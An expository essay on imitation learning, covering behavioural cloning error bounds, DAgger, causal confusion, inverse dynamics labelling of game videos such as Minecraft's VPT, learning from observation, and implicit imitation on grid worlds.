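If a car makes five steering decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, a one-minute drive has 300 steps, and the bound is 300² × 0.0001 = 9 bad steps. A ten-minute drive has 3,000 steps, and the bound is 900 bad steps, which is a hundred times as many and nearly a third of the drive.

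### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. The first policy trains on the expert's driving. After each round of labelling, the computer adds the new examples to the earlier ones and trains a new policy on all of them. This new policy drives in the next round.

After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In the early rounds the expert can also take the controls part of the time, because a poor learner spends much of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

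For a policy with error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, the bound on the extra cost is uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get the car back on course within two seconds, or ten decisions, u is at most 10. With the same error rate as before, the bounds are:

| | One minute (300 steps) | Ten minutes (3,000 steps) |
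|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, T²ε | 9 | 900 |
| DAgger, uTε with u = 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Errors without after-effects, Tε | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The table makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. Its ε covers the learner's states as well as the expert's, and a simple model may not be able to keep the error rate equally low on both. The full guarantee also has a small constant term, and the number of rounds it needs grows with the journey's length. On a mountain road where one wrong turn sends the car over the edge, u is as large as T and DAgger loses its advantage.

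Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear function of the pixels in a small image. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap in each, the kart never fell off. With an earlier iterative method, which mixed policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

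In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the screen image. A learner trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed what to do right next to it. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the correct actions for those situations, and the learner learned to get out. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a full length of about 4,200 to 4,300.

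This is harder with a real car, because a partly trained policy has to drive it and a person has to say how they would steer without being in control.

### When plain cloning is enough

The quadratic bound made cloning look much worse than methods in which the learner keeps consulting the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of this gap disappears if the clone is trained with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the clone gave to the action the expert took. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Minimising the total loss is the same as choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded journeys most probable.

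The older argument starts with the error rate per step and multiplies by T to get the chance of at least one error on a journey. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. If the clone departs from the expert on one journey in a hundred, it can lose on average at most 1% of what a journey can be worth, whether the journey has 300 steps or 3,000. For a deterministic expert, their bound on the loss is

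8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a journey can bring, |Π| is the number of policies the clone can choose from, n is the number of recorded journeys, and the result holds with probability 1 − δ. T does not appear. If every step can earn a point, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, but no longer with its square.

The bound is useful only if the clone uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, and can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues met the second condition in their experiments by giving the clone the same network design as the expert, which was itself a trained network. Longer episodes then made no significant difference to the clone's loss in controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game BeamRider. In a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length because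 longer sequences required a more complex expert.

Human drivers are not networks of a known design, so there may be no available policy that matches the driver exactly. In that case, some error remains however many journeys the computer records, and on the usual per-step measure the bound multiplies that error by T again. People also do different things in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random and there are rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T, and consulting the expert does not remove that difficulty in general.

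Steering poses a further problem because the angle is continuous, so a clone will hardly ever match it exactly, as it could when choosing among a few buttons on a game controller. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a one-millimetre offset grew by 10% at every decision, with five decisions a second, it would reach 12 centimetres after ten seconds and about 14 metres after twenty.

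The result of Simchowitz and colleagues holds even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each expert's way of acting would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the experts poorly, and any simple policy that imitates them well makes one of the systems unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues built these systems to be difficult, so the proof does not show that driving on ordinary roads poses the same difficulty. The proof does apply to IRL if the learner has only the recordings and cannot practise in the environment, so inferring a reward function would not by itself solve the problem.

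Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that do not require querying the expert repeatedly. If the system recovers from small disturbances by itself, the policy can predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out without observing the state in between, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. If it does not, the designer can add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert gets back on course. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods like DAgger. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but he had to work out the corrections himself.

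### The brake light on the dashboard

In 1988, Pomerleau also had to keep ALVINN from copying one of its inputs and ignoring the image. This input recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of the network's outputs had to give the same information about the current image. The answer hardly ever changes between consecutive images, so the network could have been right most of the time by copying. Pomerleau therefore fed random values into that input during the early stages of training.

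Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this kind of error in their 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone can learn to brake only when the light is on. But when the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so it can fail to brake for a pedestrian.

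The error barely lowers accuracy on the recorded data. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the computer makes five decisions a second. A rule that brakes whenever the dashboard light was on in the previous image is wrong when the driver starts braking and again when the driver stops. It gets the other 298 of the minute's 300 decisions right (99.3%), but it never starts braking on its own. More recordings would not help, because the light and the brake go together in all of them. Removing the dashboard from the images would force the clone to rely on the view of the road.

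De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in Atari games and simulated control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the clones' inputs. These clones did much worse, although they had strictly more information. The paper also cites earlier driving experiments in which clones given past images predicted held-out actions better but drove worse. As a remedy, it proposes training one network to work with any subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by asking the expert about some states or by running the policy and checking its score.

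DAgger can also deal with the brake light, because the learner's own drives include states where a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, and the expert labels those states "brake". Both remedies depend on information about what happens when the clone is in control, which the original recordings don't contain.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers of self-driving cars can get this information from simulators, where a collision harms nobody. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper released in 2022, Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo and Google trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Imitation alone did well in easy situations, which had many examples in the recordings. Adding reinforcement learning, with a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road, reduced failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%.

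In *RAD* (2025), Hao Gao and colleagues, some of them from the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, give causal confusion as one reason for going beyond imitation. Their policy first learns from human driving and then practises in photorealistic reconstructions of real roads. The reward penalises collisions and straying from the human's path, and training still includes imitation to keep the driving human-like. In simulated tests, the policy collided about a third as often as methods that only imitate.

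Learning to drive without human examples is also possible, at least in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, also from 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained simulated cars by having them drive among one another for 1.6 billion kilometres. The resulting policy beat earlier systems on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. However, it did not have to interpret camera images, which is a large part of what a self-driving system does in a real car.

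All these figures come from the developers' own tests in simulation, so they don't show how much safer any car is on the road. In all of them, imitation is weakest in rare and dangerous situations. In all three cases, engineers chose the rewards rather than inferring a reward function from human behaviour. Abbeel and Ng turned to apprenticeship learning because they could not say how much each part of good driving should count. Lu and Gao and their colleagues avoid most of that difficulty by specifying a few clearly bad things, such as collisions, and leaving much of the rest to imitation.

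### A driver from the 1930s

Steinhardt and Evans did not say what would go wrong if a 2016 self-driving car copied a 1930s driver. Both cars have a steering wheel, a brake and an accelerator, or equivalent electronic commands. The self-driving car cannot make hand signals, but an engineer can map them to its indicators. So the difficulty has little to do with the action space.

The cars respond differently to the same actions. A push on the pedal that brought a 1930s car gently to a halt could stop a modern one abruptly, because its brakes and tyres are better. A policy that copies pedal pressures and steering angles therefore fails. A policy that copies the intended path and speed would work better, since the new car's controller could calculate how hard to brake. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in robotics, where the policy gives target positions and a fast low-level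 controller moves the robot to them.

The road looks different too. ALVINN's hidden units learned to detect painted lines on a multi-lane road, but on a single-lane road they learned to detect its edges. In earlier training on artificial images, a network trained only on gentle bends performed poorly on a sharp one. A clone of the 1930s driver would likewise depend on whatever features predicted steering on the roads of the time, and many of those features have changed or disappeared. New demonstrations would solve this problem, but the old ones would then add little, because Pomerleau needed only five minutes of driving to train a network for a new road.

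Some situations would be missing from the recordings, such as merging into fast motorway traffic. A clone would have no action to copy there, and more recordings from the 1930s would not supply one. The car's sensors also differ from the driver's senses. A laser scanner measures distances that a person has to judge by eye, but these extra measurements do no harm to a policy that ignores them. A car without microphones, however, would not detect a horn that the driver could hear.

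A reward function would still apply after more of these changes, since arriving without hitting anyone is as sensible a goal in 2016 as it was in 1936. But a reward inferred from a 1936 driver would also include that driver's trade-offs between speed and safety, which a modern passenger might not accept. It would also give no value to obeying rules introduced later.

All of this assumes the computer has a record of the driver's actions. A car from the 1930s had no sensors on its pedals, so the computer would probably have to learn from old film.

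## Recognising actions in video: two pilots and Minecraft players

Steinhardt and Evans use the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane to show how hard it is to learn from video. A viewer could easily miss one pilot nudging the controls or nodding to the other. Each frame shows only part of the scene, and the video often jumps forward in time. It also comes with no list of the pilots' actions.

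Most methods of learning from people take such a list as input. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), a survey, describes the conventional demonstration as a sequence of states and actions. IRL usually needs the transition function as well. Sensors and a simulator supplied the list and the transition function for the parked car, but the film of the pilots provides neither.

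### Adding up everything the pilots might have done

Let oₜ be the frame at time t. The learner has the frames, but the state of the plane, sₜ, and the pilot's action, aₜ, are hidden. Steinhardt and Evans describe this situation in words. Written out, IRL would have to compute

P(R | o₀, …, oₙ) ∝ P(R) · Σ P(s₀) · ∏ₜ P(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) · P(aₜ | sₜ, R) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could lie behind the film. The factor P(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the camera records this frame if the plane is in that state and the pilot does that. P(aₜ | sₜ, R) is the behavioural model, and T gives the plane's response. For the parked car, the sensors supplied the states and actions, so the learner needed only the behavioural model.

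The number of terms in the sum grows very quickly. If the film skips ten seconds, and a pilot can pull, push or hold the control column five times a second, there are 3⁵⁰ ways to fill the gap, or about 7 × 10²³, even counting only one pilot and one control.

Imitation learning replaces P(aₜ | sₜ, R) with a policy, π(aₜ | sₜ), and looks for the policy that makes the film most probable, but the rest of the sum is unchanged. Apprenticeship learning needs the pilot's average feature totals. If any feature depends on the action, such as how hard the pilot pulls, calculating those totals means averaging over the same hidden sequences. Steinhardt and Evans therefore say that leaving out the reward doesn't help.

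Even a single step can be ambiguous. The nose of the plane rises between two frames, either because the pilot pulled back or because of a gust. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, s′) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

Suppose the nose rises 90% of the time when the pilot pulls and 10% of the time when he doesn't. If a pilot pulls in 20% of such situations, the probability that he pulled this time is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If he pulls in only 5% of them, it is 32%. The most likely label for the same two frames therefore depends on who is flying. To recognise the action, the learner needs to know something about the pilot's policy, which is what it was trying to learn. The problem goes away only when just one action could have caused the change.

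### The pilot who hits back

Steinhardt and Evans also think that deciding what counts as an action involves an assumption about values. In their example, someone attacks one of the pilots, and he hits back by reflex. If an IRL algorithm treats the blow as a choice, it will infer that the pilot puts some value on hitting the attacker or on protecting himself. It will infer nothing about his values if it treats the blow as something that happened to him, like a sneeze. Whether the blow was a choice depends on what went on in the pilot's mind before he moved, which more video wouldn't show. A designer who uses a ready-made action classifier adopts its makers' view of what counts as an action, probably without noticing.

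The objection is much weaker against imitation. A clone has to predict the blow, and the prediction is the same whether or not the pilot meant it. The clone doesn't estimate his values, so it can't get them wrong. The designer still has to decide whether the clone should copy reflexes, since an autopilot shouldn't hit people. But that is a decision about how the learner should behave, and the designer can test the result by running the clone.

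Apprenticeship learning is closer to imitation here. If one of the features is "somebody gets hit", the blow is included in the expert's total for that feature, which the learner tries to match. Its performance guarantee covers any weights the expert might have, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer whether he wanted to hit anyone. Steinhardt and Evans present the reflex as a problem for IRL and then say that methods which learn only a policy face the same challenges with video. That is true of the practical problem of working out what the pilots did, but mostly untrue of the reflex.

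### A small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one

Five years after the post, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tried to solve that practical problem for the computer game Minecraft, in which players dig, chop and build in a world made of blocks. The web has a vast number of videos of people playing it, but almost none record the keys they pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the team first paid people to play with software that recorded their keys and mouse, and trained a model on these recordings to infer the actions from the video. They then used this model to label the web videos, and trained a clone on them.

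The labelling model is an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the video before and after it. It takes 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and predicts the action at every frame. Baker and colleagues kept only the predictions for the middle 64 frames, so nearly every label is based on at least a second and a half of video on either side.

The later frames make the task much easier. From a picture of a player standing in front of a tree, a clone has to predict whether the player is about to chop it down, walk round it or open a menu, which depends on the player's plans. An inverse dynamics model can use the next second of video, where the trunk is cracking, so it only has to learn how the game responds to the attack button. On the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a clone.

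The best version trained on 1,962 hours of recorded play. On recordings it had not trained on, it got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The players earned $20 an hour, so its training data cost about $40,000. Baker and colleagues also trained clones on labels from weaker models. The clones crafted nothing when the labelling model had trained on less than ten hours of recorded play, and they improved little or not at all as its training data grew beyond 100 hours. Baker and colleagues estimate that $2,000 of recordings would have been enough for most of their results.

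Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. The team removed videos of other game modes and any with a logo or the player's face over the picture, which left about 70,000 hours. Recording that much play themselves would have cost them well over a million dollars.

### The same keys for player and program

Baker and colleagues gave the program a keyboard and mouse, so it could perform the labelled actions directly. It acts 20 times a second and has to drag items around the game's menus with the cursor, as a person does. Earlier Minecraft programs often had special commands for crafting or attacking, which make the game easier but don't match anything in a video of a human player. Only a few small differences from a person's controls remained. For example, the program couldn't type arbitrary letters into a search box, and it chose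 among 11 sizes of mouse movement in each direction.

The team also had to keep the players' action space the same. Some people play Minecraft on consoles or phones, which have different controls, so the search excluded videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned PlayStation, Xbox 360 or the pocket edition. A console video would have shown the same blocks and trees, but its labels would have described key presses that the player hadn't made.

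Even when a clone uses the same keyboard as the players, its designers must choose how it represents combinations of keys. Half the players in some situation might walk forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop what they are holding. A clone that predicts each key separately gives each of the four keys a probability of 50%, so it will sometimes walk forward and drop what it is holding, which none of the players did. Predicting whole combinations avoids this, but a list of every combination of keys and mouse movements would have about 120 million entries. Baker and colleagues reduced the list to 8,461 entries by leaving out combinations such as forward and back together, and by predicting the size of a mouse movement separately.

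They also had to decide how to handle frames in which the human players did nothing. In 35% of frames, the players pressed no key and didn't move the mouse, perhaps because they were waiting for a furnace or had left the keyboard. Early clones did nothing far more often, sometimes in 95% of frames or more. The cause may be similar to that in the example of the brake light on the dashboard, since a player who did nothing a twentieth of a second ago is probably still doing nothing. Removing these frames from the training data generally made the clones craft more. As with the pilot's reflex, the designers had to decide which human behaviour was worth copying, but they could do so by trying several rules and counting the results, without a theory of why people pause.

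### From crafting tables to diamonds

The clone trained on all 70,000 hours learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 50 seconds. It also learned to swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But in an hour of play it made only 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the paid players made 5.44. It also could not follow instructions. It had learned from thousands of people with different aims and acted like a mixture of them.

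Further training on a narrower set of about 3,000 hours of web video, from the start of the game, made the clone better at what it could already do. After training on 420 hours of video of paid players building a house, labelled with their true key presses, it could also make wooden and stone tools. The two sets of players were also doing different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the true key presses.

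The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning. The aim was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world, which usually takes a proficient person more than 20 minutes. The program got a reward for each item on the way there, from logs to iron to diamonds, and played about 1.3 million ten-minute games. These are the shares of games in which it obtained three of the items, beside the figures for human players with the same goal:

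| Item | Program | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A program given the same training without first imitating anyone never learned to collect logs reliably. Chopping one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a program that presses the attack button at random half the time will do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The clone could already chop logs, but reinforcement learning could still erase skills needed late in the sequence, such as smelting, before they became useful. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving too far from the clone's policy. Without it, the program did not progress beyond crafting tables.

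Engineers wrote this reward function themselves, as they did for the self-driving cars trained in simulators. It was easy to write because the order in which Minecraft players obtain these items is well known. The skills needed to earn the reward came from the human videos.

*Video PreTraining* shows that action recognition from web video can be good enough to learn from, which Steinhardt and Evans had expected to be difficult with the techniques of 2017. But Minecraft videos are far easier to interpret than the film of the pilots. The screen shows nearly everything the player could see, there is only one player to follow, and anyone can record a labelled sample at home. To apply the method to pilots, someone could put sensors and a camera in a flight simulator and train an inverse dynamics model on the recordings. The model might recognise a hand pulling a lever, but it would still miss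 a nudge that the pilot's arm hides from the camera.

### Reading the buttons off the screen

Later projects extended the approach from one game to many. *D2E* (2025) trains an inverse dynamics model on recordings from a range of games and uses it to label YouTube videos of other games. The model's accuracy varies widely on games outside its training data. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) quote its accuracy on keyboard actions as 63% in Battlefield 6 and 28% in Ogu and the Secret Forest.

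A group led by NVIDIA avoided most of the inference by using videos that show the player's inputs. Some players put a picture of a gamepad in the corner of their videos, with each button lighting up as they press it. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such videos for *NitroGen*. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing the video with about 300 templates, and a neural network then reads the buttons and joystick positions. They trained this network on eight million artificial images in which they had drawn the gamepads themselves, so they knew the correct readings. On games where they had recorded the true inputs, the network read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, and its joystick readings explained 84% of the variation in the true positions.

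They kept only stretches of video in which the player was doing something at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also blacked out the gamepad before training the clone. Otherwise it could have learned to read the player's actions from the overlay in the corner of the screen, and would have failed in a game without one.

All the games share one action space, the buttons and joysticks of a standard gamepad, which makes it possible to train a single policy. But the same button may trigger a jump in one game and an attack in another, and players can reassign buttons within a game. Magne and colleagues count this among the sources of noise in their data.

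To find out how much carries over to a new game, they trained the clone without one of the games, then trained it further on 30 hours of that game. In a 3D role-playing game, it completed 52% more combat tasks and 25% more navigation tasks than an identical network trained on the 30 hours alone. Combat and navigation are similar in many games. For tasks peculiar to that game, the gain was only 5%. The clone reacts to a single frame and can't plan far ahead or follow instructions.

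A learner can choose actions that don't exist in the game it is playing, even with a common keyboard. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that an agent trained on more than 20,000 hours of games tended to produce actions from its training data that were invalid in the current game. The developers therefore substituted actions at random during training, so that the agent had to rely on written instructions that listed the available actions and what they did. This is a mild version of the transfer problem that Steinhardt and Evans describe, and the developers could reduce it because every game came with a known list of controls.

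### What an accuracy of 90% can hide

A single figure for accuracy says little about rare actions. Say a player brakes in 10 frames out of 1,000, and a model finds five of them but also reports braking in five frames where it didn't happen. It is right in 99% of frames, yet it misses half the braking. Pillai and colleagues therefore prefer the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of presses the model finds, FP the number it invents and FN the number it misses. In this example the score is 10/20, or 0.5. They point out that Baker and colleagues reported only one accuracy figure for all the keys in Minecraft.

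Pillai and colleagues trained small inverse dynamics models on the racing game Trackmania and the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077. The Trackmania model had an accuracy of 94%, but its average F1 score over five keys was 0.79. For Cyberpunk, the accuracy was 91% and the F1 score 0.62. They had only about 25 minutes of training video for Trackmania and an hour for Cyberpunk, so a larger model with more data would probably do better.

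More data would not remove every error. When a car in Trackmania was stuck against a barrier and the player reversed to the right, the moving camera made the car appear to go forwards to the left, and the model labelled it that way. Braking in mid-air has no visible effect until the car lands, and steering into a wall may change only the angle of the wheels. If an unseen input has no effect, missing it does not harm a clone, but some unseen inputs have effects that appear later, such as using up a limited supply.

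When the video doesn't show which action was taken, the best guess is whatever players usually do, as in the calculation for the two pilots. Pillai and colleagues found signs of this in Trackmania. Clones that predicted the next key scored about 0.9 for accelerating and 0.8 for steering, while the best inverse dynamics model, which could also use later frames, scored only 0.92 and 0.87. They suspect that this model had partly learned the average player's policy, though they say this needs checking. Such labels would be good enough to train a clone of the average player. They would be worst for an unusually good player, because the model would tend to replace that player's uncommon moves with common ones.

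### Learning from states alone

A learner that can practise may not need to know the demonstrator's actions. The computer in the car park could drive its own car at random, record how each action moves the car, and then work out which of its own actions would produce the movements in the security camera's footage.

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The learner first explores, recording its states and actions, and fits an inverse dynamics model by choosing the parameters θ that maximise

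∏ᵢ p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

It then applies the model to each pair of consecutive states in the demonstration and takes the most probable action, ãᵢ. Finally, it clones these inferred actions by choosing the policy parameters φ that maximise ∏ᵢ π_φ(ãᵢ | sᵢ). In a longer version, the learner tries out the new policy, improves the inverse dynamics model with the transitions it observes, and repeats the process.

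They tested it on four simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a four-legged "ant" run. On the ant, it did almost as well as Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, which has access to the demonstrator's actions. On a task where a car has to get up a hill, it did worse than the methods with that access. The basic version did all its practice before the demonstrations arrived, and the adversarial method needed at least 40 times as many trials to catch up. For the ant, the basic version's practice took 500,000 steps.

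The inferred actions belong to the learner's action space, so an electric car without a clutch could learn from a video of a car that has one, if the electric car can make the same movements. The experiments don't test this, because the demonstrator in each task was a program with the same simulated body as the learner.

Exploration is the weak point, because a learner can't recognise an action whose effect it has never produced. In Minecraft, a random player would never chop down a tree, and Baker and colleagues give this as their reason for paying people to play instead.

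Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) went a step further in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, which doesn't infer the demonstrator's actions. It changes Ho and Ermon's method so that the discriminator receives two consecutive states instead of a state and an action. The learner tries to match how often the demonstrator makes each transition:

ρ(s, s′) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

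The first sum is over all the actions that could lead from s to s′, so different actions with the same effect count as the same behaviour. Torabi and colleagues say they intend this, because they want the learner's actions to have the same effects as the demonstrator's.

Pairs of states are necessary because matching single states can fail. Two cars driving round a roundabout in opposite directions spend equal time at every point on it, so if the state is only the car's position, a learner that matches single states may go round the wrong way. Pairs of consecutive states distinguish the two directions because they show which position follows which.

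With states given as numbers, the new method did about as well as the original method, which is also given the actions. It did much better than behavioural cloning from observation on most tasks, including hopping and walking, where early mistakes probably compounded. With images, it did worse than the demonstrator but as well as a program that learned from images with the true reward. Both the demonstrator and the learner were simulated, with the same body and the same camera view.

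Some researchers use an approach between the two. According to *Pixels to Play* (2025), most robotics papers that learn from unlabelled video infer "latent" actions, which are codes for whatever changed between one frame and the next. The researchers train a policy to produce these codes and later map them to a robot's real commands. They have to deal with the difference between bodies in this second step, which needs some recordings of the robot itself.

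### Which part of the claim survives

Steinhardt and Evans wrote that methods which learn a policy must recognise an agent's actions to infer that policy. This is true if the aim is to learn the demonstrator's own policy, but someone who wants only a good policy, or one with the same effects, can often do without the actions. Apprenticeship learning could do so from the start if the features described only states, as they did in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator. On a real road, an overhead camera could measure those features.

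The learner still has to recognise the states, which can be as hard as recognising actions. A film of the cockpit may not show the plane's height, its speed or the position of its flaps, and a cut in the film removes transitions that the adversarial method tries to match. The learner also has to practise, either in a simulator or in a real plane where it can make mistakes safely, which partly brings back the assumption of known dynamics. *Video PreTraining* labelled the actions in videos and cloned them without any practice by the learner, but it needed people to record their actions in the same game.

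IRL can use the same shortcut. A reward function that scores only states or transitions needs no record of actions, and Torabi and colleagues derive their adversarial method from this kind of IRL. The original comparison therefore still holds in a weaker form. The learner has to work out what happened in a video whether or not it infers a reward, but in either case it may not need to know which actions caused it.

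Matching states works less well when an action matters mainly because another person responds to it. If one pilot nods and the other lowers the flaps, the nod doesn't directly change the plane's state. A learner that matches only the plane's states would have no reason to nod, and a human co-pilot would keep waiting for the signal.

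## A grid-world learner that cannot make its teacher's moves

Torabi and colleagues gave the learner and the demonstrator the same simulated body, so the learner could make every movement it saw. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2003), Price and Boutilier studied a learner without that advantage. The demonstrator, which they call the mentor, has to cross a 10-by-10 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and can move north, south, east and west. The learner has to make the same journey but can move only north, south, north-east and south-west. Both are programs, so the experiment isolates the difference in action spaces from anything peculiar to people.

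The mentor needs 18 moves, nine east and nine south. The learner has no east move, but it can get one cell further east by moving north-east and south, in either order. Its shortest route takes 27 moves. Only the north-east move takes it east, so it needs nine of those, and because they also carry it up nine rows, it needs 18 moves south.

A behavioural clone would have no move to make wherever the mentor goes east, which is half the journey. Price and Boutilier's learner is an ordinary reinforcement learner that also watches a mentor. It has its own reward function, written by a designer, but does not know at first what its own moves do. At every step it sees which cell the mentor is in, but not which action the mentor took. Price and Boutilier call this implicit imitation, because the learner treats the mentor's movements as evidence about the world and is free not to copy them.

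### Borrowing the mentor's experience

A reinforcement learner of this kind keeps an estimate V(s) for each cell, the expected discounted reward from there onwards. It updates the estimate with a Bellman backup, which sets the value of a cell to the reward in it plus γ times the expected value of the next cell under the learner's best move. A beginner hasn't learned where its moves lead, so a reward in the far corner has almost no effect on its estimates near the start, and it wanders at random until it happens to reach that corner.

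The augmented backup counts the mentor's next step as one more option:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max{ maxₐ Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′), Σ T_m(s′|s) · V(s′) }

Both sums run over the possible next cells s′. T(s′|s,a) is the learner's estimate of how likely its own move a is to take it from s to s′, and T_m(s′|s) is how often the learner has seen the mentor go from s to s′. The reward R is the learner's own, so the mentor's goals don't enter the calculation.

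Suppose that the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and nobody ever slips. The cell the mentor occupies just before the goal gets a value of 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the starting cell 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15. The learner therefore has values that rise along the mentor's path before it has made a useful move. It still has to find out which of its own moves keep it on that path, so it tries the one whose effects look most like the mentor's.

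A mentor keeps to a few paths, and a learner that guessed at the mentor's behaviour elsewhere could go badly wrong. The learner therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from both estimates, the one based on its own experience and the one based on the mentor's, and uses the higher result.

When the learner has the same four moves as the mentor, the method works very well. In a maze of 25 by 25 cells with a shortest route of 133 steps, a learner on its own took about 200,000 steps to find the goal reliably, while one that watched a mentor took about 20,000. The mentor doesn't need to share the learner's goal. In another maze, the mentor was heading elsewhere, but its path ran through a short cut lined with cells that send an agent back to the start. Learners with and without a mentor first found the long way round, but only the one with a mentor went on to discover the short cut, which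 almost doubled the rate at which it reached its goal.

### A value that the learner cannot reach

The augmented backup assumes that one of the learner's moves has the same effect as the mentor's move. On the 10 by 10 grid, this is false wherever the mentor moves east. In the bottom row, one cell short of the goal, the backup uses the mentor's step to assign a value of 0.9, but the learner's best route, north-east and then south, is worth 0.81. At the start, the backup gives a value of 0.15, while the true value is 0.9²⁷, or about 0.06.

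The overestimates keep drawing the learner back to the same cells to look for a move that doesn't exist. More experience doesn't help, because the learner is right about what the mentor does there. The penalty for uncertainty doesn't help either, because little uncertainty remains after enough observations.

Price and Boutilier therefore added a feasibility test. For every cell s′ that could come next, the learner compares the mentor's chance of going there with its own under move a:

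|T(s′|s,a) − T_m(s′|s)| / σ > z

where σ is the pooled standard deviation of the two estimates and z is a threshold that depends on how sure the learner needs to be. If the difference exceeds the threshold for any next cell, move a is not the mentor's move. If this rules out all four of the learner's moves, the mentor's step is infeasible in that cell, and the learner goes back to ordinary backups there. Until it has enough data for the test, it assumes that it can do what the mentor does. This assumption tends to correct itself, because an inflated value attracts the learner to the very cell where it needs more data.

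They compared three learners on the open grid, all with the diagonal moves and a 5% chance that a move goes astray. The one with a mentor and the feasibility test reached the best possible success rate much sooner than the one with no mentor. The third had a mentor but no feasibility test. It succeeded occasionally early on, then kept getting stuck trying to repeat moves it could not make, and only the random errors freed it. The learner with no mentor easily overtook it, so on this grid, watching an expert with different abilities helped only if the learner could recognise what it was unable to copy.

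The same thing happened when the learner had all the mentor's moves but faced obstacles that the mentor didn't. A move into an obstacle leaves the learner where it is, so the same move, such as going east, can have different effects for the two agents. Price and Boutilier regard differences in moves and in obstacles as ultimately equivalent, and they are for this learner, since either way it sees a transition that it cannot reproduce. In the hardest version, obstacles blocked all but two of the cells on the mentor's path. The learner with the feasibility test built a parallel path and did slightly better than the solitary learner. Without the test, the learner got stuck at a doorway from which the mentor's path led into a wall.

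### Bridging the gap

The feasibility test can go too far because it discards all of the mentor's advice in a cell. If the learner hasn't yet found its own way past the cell, the high values beyond it no longer reach the cells before it, and the learner stops favouring that direction. On the open grid, the learner often finds a way round by chance before this happens.

For harder cases, Price and Boutilier added *k-step repair*. When a mentor's step turns out to be infeasible, the learner first checks whether it already knows how to rejoin the mentor's path further on within k moves. If it doesn't, it searches by random walks of k² moves, which end about k cells away on average, and keeps the borrowed value meanwhile. After n failed attempts it gives up on that cell. On the open grid they used k = 3 and n = 20, so the learner tries up to 20 walks of nine moves each. Two random moves have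 the same effect as one east move an eighth of the time (south and north-east, in either order), so a search will usually find this combination.

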